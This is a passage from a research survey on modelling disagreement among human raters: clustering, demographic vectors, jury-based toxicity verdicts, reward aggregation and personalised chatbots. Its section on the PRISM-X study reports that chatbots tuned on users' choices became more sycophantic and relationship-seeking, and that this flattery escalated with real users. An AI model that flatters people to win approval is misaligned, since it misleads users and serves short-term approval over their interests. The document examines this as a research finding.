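The design also weakens the test on held-out data. The test raters had labeled only test tweets, so their clusters came from the same labels that the models were asked to predict. Fine-tuning a separate language model for each cluster raised the average F1 on the clusters' majority labels from 59.7 to 79.7. But the baseline had no fine-tuning, and a single model fine-tuned on everyone's labels might have achieved much of the gain.

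Training models only on items that divide groups can exaggerate the differences between those groups. Mohammadi and colleagues further trained each cluster's model to prefer that cluster's label on tweets that divided the clusters. The model for cluster 1 then labeled 1.5% of tweets "yes" and the model for cluster 3 labeled 95.3% "yes", both far more extreme than the rates of the people they represented. Adding tweets on which the clusters agreed brought the rates back to 22.8% and 55.0%.

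### Demographics or individual identity?

Membership in the English clusters was not significantly associated with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. Ethnicity had the strongest association, with a Cramér's V of 0.13 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Mohammadi and colleagues tested each attribute separately, so a combination of attributes could still be associated with membership.

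Raj tested whether the age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency of PRISM's raters were related to the slopes and offsets of their personal rating lines. After a correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and offset remained significant, and it explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets. If there were two groups of equal size, their average offsets would differ by 2 × √0.018 = 0.27 standard deviations, or about three points on the 100-point scale.

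Offsets cancel in comparisons, so this difference does not affect which response a person prefers. Slopes are harder to interpret because a shallow slope can mean that a rater uses a narrow part of the scale, or that the rater likes different responses from those the pooled model scores highly.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analyzed human ratings of harmful language with a regression that included raters' characteristics, features of the texts, and interactions between the two. In a hate speech dataset with 1,385 raters and an offensiveness dataset with 262, no rater characteristic had a clear effect across all texts, but some interactions had clear effects. In the offensiveness data, for example, the number of hateful words in a text affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'.

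Interactions matter more for preference models than overall differences do, because they can change which response a group ranks first.

An earlier analysis of the offensiveness data had found overall demographic differences. Maurer and colleagues suggest that these may have disappeared in their regression because it gives each rater a separate baseline. The average rater supplied about 50 labels. If differences between baselines account for a fifth of the variance, treating those labels as independent makes the standard error of a difference between groups too small by a factor of √(1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 3.3. Their method also shrinks small, uncertain effects toward zero, so it may have missed weak ones.

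Another approach is to give a model the raters' demographics and measure whether its predictions improve. Orlikowski and colleagues did this in 2023 with human labels of toxic comments. They grouped raters by one attribute at a time and gave each group its own layer. The resulting model did no better than a model without demographics or one that assigned raters to groups at random.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) disagree with that conclusion in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*. They argue that single attributes are too crude, so their model uses a contrastive loss similar to AART's to turn a rater's full list of attributes into a vector. In two-dimensional plots of the vectors from a hate speech dataset, raters were partly separated by race and income.

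Some of that separation is built into the model, which computes each vector from demographics alone and so always gives two people with identical attributes the same vector. The plots can also exaggerate the separation, because Zhang and Çöltekin made them with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighboring points together but does not reliably preserve the distances between groups.

They therefore also counted how many of each rater's 50 nearest neighbors in the full vector space shared a given attribute with that rater. The table shows the results for the hate speech data. The last column, calculated from their figures, is (observed − chance) / (1 − chance), the observed increase over chance as a share of the largest possible increase.

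| Attribute | Neighbors who share it | Expected by chance | Ratio | Share of possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 63% | 24% | 2.6 | 51% |
| Political ideology | 42% | 16% | 2.6 | 30% |
| Income | 71% | 34% | 2.1 | 56% |
| Age group | 47% | 23% | 2.0 | 30% |
| Gender | 83% | 50% | 1.6 | 65% |
| Race | 83% | 69% | 1.2 | 45% |

Zhang and Çöltekin compare attributes by the ratio, which ranks education first and race last among these six. But when 69% of neighbors match by chance, the ratio can't exceed 1.5. By the measure in the last column, gender comes first and race ranks above ideology and age. Neither measure shows how much of the clustering comes from people's labels, because Zhang and Çöltekin compare the vectors only with randomly placed raters. Training the same model on shuffled labels would be a better control.

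The evidence from prediction is also mixed. Their model reached an F1 of 72.5 on hate speech with one text encoder, compared with 41.5 for a text-only model trained on majority labels. With two other encoders, it led by only about one point. On toxic comments, the lead was 16 points with the first encoder and three to four with the others. Their other text-only model learned from individual labels, but it used a separate head for each rater, which works badly when raters give so few labels. The experiments did not include a text-only model that learns from individual labels with one shared output, so even the smaller gains may not come entirely from demographics.

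A detailed list of attributes can also work like a rater ID. The hate speech data record eight levels of education, six age groups, three genders, two categories of race and two of sexuality. That gives 576 combinations for about 2,300 raters, even before counting ideology and income. Nearly all the test raters also appeared in training, so the model could have learned the habits of particular people. A 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues found that adding demographics improved the predictions of fine-tuned language models, but largely because the models learned how individual raters behaved. Testing on unseen raters would help show whether a model has learned group patterns or individual habits.

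### Do the same vectors come back?

Eldagla and colleagues simulated raters with planted taste directions and tested whether the direction RBD learned for each rater was closest to that rater's own planted direction. RBD succeeded for only about half of the raters, although its success rate was about 16 points higher than LoRe's. In the same kind of simulation, a rater's own learned direction predicted 91% of held-out choices, so a vector can predict well without identifying the right person.

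Large groups were easier to recover. When Eldagla and colleagues planted two opposing tastes in PRISM's response embeddings, RBD matched 98–100% of raters to the correct group. Without a planted taste, it matched 47–56%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Training on Community Alignment's human raters with ten different random seeds produced nearly identical population directions, with an average cosine of 0.9999 between them after 10,000 steps. After 1,500 steps, the average was 0.82 and some cosines were as low as 0.68. The runs appeared to have found several distinct solutions at that point because training was unfinished.

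The raters' own directions were almost as stable, with a cosine of 0.9998 across seeds. Every rater's direction was nearly the same as the population direction, so this stability is not evidence that the model had found stable individual tastes. A test for those has to remove the shared part first.

Vectors can also differ a great deal even when they represent similar tastes. Eldagla and colleagues fitted a population direction to each of two random halves of the raters. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.37, but their scores for held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92.

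A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the two responses in a pair differ in conciseness by a typical amount of 1 and in warmth by only 0.1, and the two differences are unrelated. Rater 1 has weights of (1, 2) on these features and rater 2 has (1, −2). The cosine between the weights is (1 − 4) / 5 = −0.6, so the raters look like near opposites. The correlation between their score gaps is

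(1 × 1 × 1² + 2 × (−2) × 0.1²) / (1² + 2² × 0.1²) = 0.96 / 1.04 = 0.92.

They would usually choose the same response, because the responses hardly differ in the feature they disagree about. Clustering these raters by their weights would separate them, but clustering them by their predicted scores on a common set of responses would not. Scores also have the advantage that they don't depend on an arbitrary choice of basis, unlike the weights in a factorized model.

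Even the taste that raters shared did not transfer well between datasets. The population direction learned from PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, while the ready-made reward model predicted 63.6%. A direction that recurs within one dataset may therefore reflect that dataset's prompts and responses as much as people's general values.

### Naming a direction

Researchers can interpret a direction by comparing it with a concept direction, which represents a single quality such as confidence. To find a concept direction, they have a language model write pairs of responses that differ in that quality, then average the differences between the paired responses' embeddings. Eldagla and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce eleven concept directions and compared them with Community Alignment's population direction.

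Seven of the eleven were more closely aligned with the population direction than random directions usually are. Confidence was the most closely aligned, but its cosine was only 0.077. It therefore accounts for about 0.6% of the population direction's squared length, so calling that direction a preference for confidence would leave out nearly all of it.

The concept directions also depended on which model wrote the examples. Eldagla and colleagues repeated the procedure for six concepts with a second model and the same prompts. The table shows the cosine between the two models' directions.

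| Concept | Cosine between the two models' directions |
|---|---|
| Repetition | −0.25 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
| Creativity | 0.95 |

For repetition, the directions computed from the two models' examples pointed partly in opposite ways, although both models had written suitable examples. A researcher could therefore conclude from one model's examples that raters dislike repetition, and from the other's that they like it. The difference can't be explained by having too few examples, because directions computed from separate halves of one model's examples had cosines of 0.85 to 0.99. With the second model's examples, the diversity direction was no longer more closely aligned with the population direction than expected by chance.

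Some concepts are hard to tell apart. For example, the directions for safety and values had a cosine similarity of 0.98, so a rater who appeared to care about one would appear to care about the other. Eldagla and colleagues recommend reporting which model wrote the examples, or averaging over several models.

They also checked response length, which avoids this problem because it can be measured directly. Choosing the longer response by word count predicted only 50.8% of 66,540 held-out choices, so on average raters had almost no preference about length. Individual raters could still have preferences, because those who like long responses and those who like short ones would cancel out in the average.

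### Values inferred from surveys

The best evidence that a learned vector can represent human values comes from surveys. *VISTA* used World Values Survey answers from 5,652 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each person answered about 130 questions on topics such as religion, politics and immigration. An encoder based on VPL, with an added loss like SPL's to prevent collapse, summarized each person's answers in 32 numbers.

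Predictions of held-out answers were 8.7 points more accurate with a person's own vector than with someone else's. This comparison can overstate the gain over a pooled model, but the answers had a strong common structure. When VISTA chose which questions to ask, one answer provided 44% of the improvement available from a person's full set of answers, two provided 70%, and about eight provided 94%.

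VISTA then converts a person's vector into a steering vector, which it adds to the internal activations of Llama-3-8B so that the model answers as that person would. The steering vectors varied most along a direction that corresponded to religious traditionalism, and people were spread smoothly along it, with no clusters. For people not used in training, the position implied by the steered model's answers correlated at 0.73 with their actual position. On PrimeX, a survey of 858 Americans, the main direction concerned whether the world is safe or dangerous, and the correlation was 0.59. The encoder had not been retrained for that survey.

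VISTA also compares its main steering direction with data that the encoder was never given. The British respondents had completed a separate questionnaire on moral foundations, which produces a "binding" score for how much a person values loyalty, authority and purity. The steering direction had a correlation of 0.49 with this score.

The paper emphasizes a higher correlation of 0.73 for the same check, but that is the correlation between people's actual survey answers and the model's predictions of them. The questionnaire served only to choose the direction along which to compare them. The correlation of 0.49 is therefore the better measure of agreement with an independent source. It is substantial, but leaves about three quarters of the variance in the binding score unexplained.

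Surveys may work better than comparisons of chatbot responses because survey questions are directly about values. A choice between two responses can depend on length, tone or accuracy, and may have little to do with the person's values. Researchers could measure that connection by inferring one vector from a person's survey answers and another from their choices between responses, then testing how well each predicts the other. VISTA's results don't establish how strong the connection would be, and the paper acknowledges that earlier research found only modest and uneven correlations between people's stated values and their behavior.

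## What are predictions of individual raters used for?

Predictions of individual choices can be useful even when the vectors used to make them reveal little about a person's values. Developers can use these predictions to decide whose judgment counts, to train one chatbot for people who disagree, or to adapt a chatbot to each person.

### Choosing whose judgment counts

A toxicity classifier trained on majority votes gives each group of people influence roughly in proportion to its share of the raters. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the operator of a website set that influence directly. It uses a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. The system judges a new comment in four steps.

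1. The operator fills twelve jury seats by naming traits, such as six women and six men. The seats can depend on the comment, with more women for one about women's rights.
2. The system draws raters with those traits at random from the dataset.
3. A model predicts each juror's rating from the text, a learned vector for the juror and learned vectors for the juror's demographic groups.
4. The system averages the twelve predictions, repeats the draw for 100 juries, and takes the median of their averages. A result of 1 or more counts as toxic.

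Unlike in comparisons, a rater's general strictness matters here, because the verdict depends on a fixed threshold.

On new comments, an ordinary classifier's predictions of one person's rating were off by 0.90 on average. A version of the jury model given only the juror's demographic groups was off by 0.81, and the full model by 0.61, so most of the improvement came from modeling the individual. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 with the ordinary classifier to 0.65 with the full model.

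Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to compose juries. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-white raters, and they reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions. Some of those decisions may have changed because the model was better rather than because the people were different. The comparison didn't include a jury with the same makeup as the dataset, which would have separated the two effects.

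One objection is that an operator can pick a jury to get the verdict they want. Gordon and colleagues reply that majority voting also has an implicit jury, in this case 74% white, and that operators should publish their juries so that others can challenge them. Publishing a jury addresses the worry about hidden choices, but the predicted votes can still be wrong.

Giving a group more seats also gives more weight to the model's errors about that group. If a small group holds six of the twelve seats, and the model predicts its members' ratings 0.4 too low because it learned mostly from other people, every jury's average is 0.2 too low. A comment that the real jurors would rate 1.1 then gets 0.9 and stays up. Drawing 100 juries doesn't help, because they all share the error, and their agreement makes the verdict look more certain than it is. Such errors matter in practice because the moderators'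 juries had 31.5 times the dataset's share of non-binary raters. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the median offers little protection against systematic errors, and they recommend reporting accuracy separately for each group.

The system in *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) selects whose predicted ratings to use, instead of leaving that choice to an operator. One language model identifies the group a post targets. Another predicts ratings from the post and a written description of the rater, including demographics and answers to survey questions about online experiences. The system then uses the predicted ratings of raters who belong to the targeted group.

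They used the same human ratings as Gordon and colleagues. For members of the targeted group, the error in predicting individual ratings fell from 0.89 with a text-only model to 0.73, and the error in predicting the group's average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59. Using only a rater's race, social media use, and whether they consider toxic posts a problem worked about as well as using the full list of demographics. *PluriHarms* (2026) also supports asking about experience, because having experienced online toxicity and using social media often were the strongest predictors of higher harm ratings among its human raters.

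This method can also select the wrong groups to consult. In a check of 100 posts, it identified exactly the right groups for 58% and at least one right group for 81%. Its accuracy for particular groups of raters is unclear. Fleisig and colleagues report errors above 1.24 for transgender, liberal and politically independent raters. Those figures are hard to reconcile with an overall error of about 0.7, because liberals and independents make up most of the dataset's raters.

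A deeper objection is that predicted opinions could become an excuse for not asking people. Fleisig and colleagues agree that predictions are no substitute for including minorities in data collection. They suggest using the predictions to find posts on which the targeted group probably disagrees with the majority, then sending those posts to human raters.

Later work has tried to improve the predictions and to collect ratings directly from the groups that posts target. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) matched or beat Jury Learning on every dataset it tested, with the clearest gain on safety ratings. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) asked people whether posts would be toxic to a particular group, with three raters from that group and three from outside it for each post. Raters inside and outside the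 group disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders called posts toxic more often overall, but they underestimated the harm in posts about Asian people. These results suggest that asking the targeted group can just as well lead to fewer removals, although several moderators in the jury study had expected more diverse juries to remove more comments.

### Training one model for people who disagree

A company that offers everyone the same chatbot has to combine the rewards predicted for individual raters. Suppose seven raters of type A like concise responses, three of type B like detailed ones, and a third kind of response gives a short answer followed by the details.

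| Response | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Average over ten raters | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 3 | −2 | 1.5 | −2 |
| Detailed | −2 | 3 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Short answer, then details | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average favors the concise response. The worst-off type does best with the short answer followed by details.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* puts both rules in one family. With N raters, a response's combined reward is

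(1/α) log[(1/N) Σ_i exp(α r_i)].

As α approaches zero, this becomes the average, and as α approaches minus infinity, it becomes the lowest reward. Values in between give extra weight to raters with low rewards. In the example, the preferred response changes at about α = −0.17, so even a little extra weight on the minority is enough to reject the concise response.

The maximin objective of Chakraborty and colleagues also protects the worst-off type, but it first averages each type's reward over the chatbot's responses:

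max_π min_u { E[r_u] } − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the chatbot, u is a type of rater, and the last term keeps the chatbot close to the original model, π_ref. After learning the types by expectation–maximization, the algorithm repeatedly finds the type with the lowest average reward and trains the chatbot to raise that reward. Averaging before taking the lowest reward matters. If only the concise and detailed responses existed, a chatbot that tossed a coin to choose between them would give each type an average reward of 0.5, so maximin would prefer it to a chatbot that always gave the same one. Taking the lowest reward for each response before averaging would score the coin toss at −2, the same as always giving either response.

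Chakraborty and colleagues tested the maximin objective on three pairs of groups simulated by GPT-4, which also judged the results. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, the minority preferred a chatbot trained on a pooled reward to the untuned model in only 45–46% of comparisons. The maximin chatbot won 54.5–60% for every group. But when the groups were equal in size, the pooled chatbot won 52–56%, one to eight points less than the maximin chatbot. With only 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about seven points.

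The main objection is that maximin depends on the arbitrary zero point of each type's rewards. If all of type B's rewards were 4 higher, the lowest reward for the concise response would be 2 and maximin would select it. The average would still rank the responses in the same order, though multiplying one type's rewards by a constant could change that order. A developer can measure rewards from a common starting point, such as the reward each person gets from the untuned model. That makes the calculation well defined but assumes that everyone is equally satisfied at that point.

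Maximin is also sensitive to errors about minorities, because it trains the model for whichever type appears worst off. If hard assignment fills a rare type's group mostly with raters of the common type, as in the earlier example, maximin protects a group that consists mostly of the majority. Moving α closer to zero reduces the effect of such an error, but it also reduces the protection for a real minority.

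Raters can also exploit the rule. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* describes raters who express their preference between two answers as probabilities. All but one give the answers 20% and 80%, while the last rater believes 60% and 40%. Taking the lowest figure for each answer and rescaling gives 33% and 67%. If the last rater instead reports 87% and 13%, the result is 60% and 40%, which matches that rater's true opinion no matter how many other raters there are.

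The paper's remedy is to charge each rater for the effect on everyone else:

cost to rater i = Σ_{j≠i} d(P_j, result) − min_p Σ_{j≠i} d(P_j, p),

where P_j is rater j's reported opinion and d measures the distance between two opinions. The cost is the extra distance that rater i's report puts between the others and the result. With a rule that minimizes total distance, the paper proves that honesty is always a rater's best strategy, provided raters care only about the charge and how close the result is to their own view. But a rater who agrees with everyone else pays almost nothing, while an honest dissenter who moves the result pays for it. A scheme meant to protect minority views could therefore discourage the people who hold them from taking part.

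### A model for each person

Giving everyone a different chatbot avoids having to combine their rewards. *PRISM-X* is the most direct test of whether people prefer the result. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries in 2025, about two years after they had given their original ratings. Each participant compared four chatbots without knowing which was which:

- Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without further training
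- the same model tuned on all PRISM participants' choices together
- the same model tuned with P-RLHF, using the participant's own soft prompt
- an untuned Llama model that received a written description of the participant

Participants held four conversations with each chatbot, about a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. They first picked the best of four responses to their opening message. After talking to all four chatbots for at least two minutes, participants ranked and rated the chatbots and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

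| Chatbot | Picked after first response | Rating compared with untuned model (0–100 scale) | Weekly price compared with untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Untuned | 22.0% | – | – |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The two tuned chatbots together won 60% of first choices, compared with 50% by chance. The pooled model's lead over the untuned one was about three quarters as large as the personal model's, in both ratings and price. Based on the first choices, people would pick the personal model over the pooled one about 53% of the time. In the earlier P-RLHF test, where GPT-4o played the users, the personalized chatbots won 62–66%.

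Even this small advantage is uncertain. It was significant for ratings, borderline for first choices, and not significant for which chatbot people ranked first after the conversations. The two models also differed in their training loss. Giving participants a chatbot with someone else's soft prompt would have shown how much their own contributed. Outdated preferences probably don't explain the small gap, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

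Response length accounts for much of the preference for tuned chatbots. First responses averaged about 355 characters from the tuned chatbots, 306 from the untuned one and 262 from the one with a written description. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being picked by 1.57, so the tuned chatbots' 49 extra characters over the untuned one would raise their odds by about 25%. Their actual advantages over the untuned chatbot were 46% for personal tuning and 31% for pooled tuning.

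The most serious objection to tuning on people's choices is that it teaches a chatbot to please them in the moment. GPT-5.4 graded the conversations on scales from 1 to 10, and the tuned chatbots scored 0.50 points higher than the others on sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) and 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool). Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even after the researchers accounted for length. The study was too short to measure harm, but it shows how training on short-term approval can strengthen these traits.

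These increases are for both tuned chatbots together, so they are not evidence that personal tuning is worse than pooled tuning. People also had a better reason to like the tuned chatbots, which gave more specific answers. Multiplying each increase by its association with ratings gives about 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. A developer could try to keep the specificity while penalizing the other two, but some users might rate the result lower.

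The average result is weak evidence about people with unusual tastes. The tastes that a chatbot learns from everyone else suit them least, so they have the most to gain from a personal model but also depend most on an accurate soft prompt. With four trials per person, the experiment can't reliably identify who benefited.

### Simulated users in place of people

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment using GPT-4o to simulate each participant from their demographics and written statements. In one version, the simulated user ranked the four conversations the real person had held. In the other, it held its own conversations first.

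| Judge | Picked the participant's favorite | Ranked the chatbot in the first position best | Ranked the chatbot in the last position best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 68.8% | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| Simulated user, reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| Simulated user, holding its own conversations | 32.3% | 44.9% | 7.2% |

Chance is 25% in every column. The 68.8% is how often participants' ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favorite.

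Averaged over everyone, the simulated users' preferences closely matched those of people, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 across the four chatbots. But the simulated users who read the real conversations ranked the pooled model above the personal one, while people ranked the personal one higher. Simulation was therefore good enough to show that tuning helps, but unreliable for judging whether personal tuning improves on pooled tuning.

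The simulated users also favored stock debate topics such as universal basic income, while real people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. On the 1–10 scale, the simulated users' sycophancy averaged 3.4, compared with 1.2 for real people. In conversations with real people, a more sycophantic message from either side tended to make the other side's next message more sycophantic. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the chatbot became less so. A developer who tested only on simulated users could therefore miss the mutual escalation that occurs with real ones.
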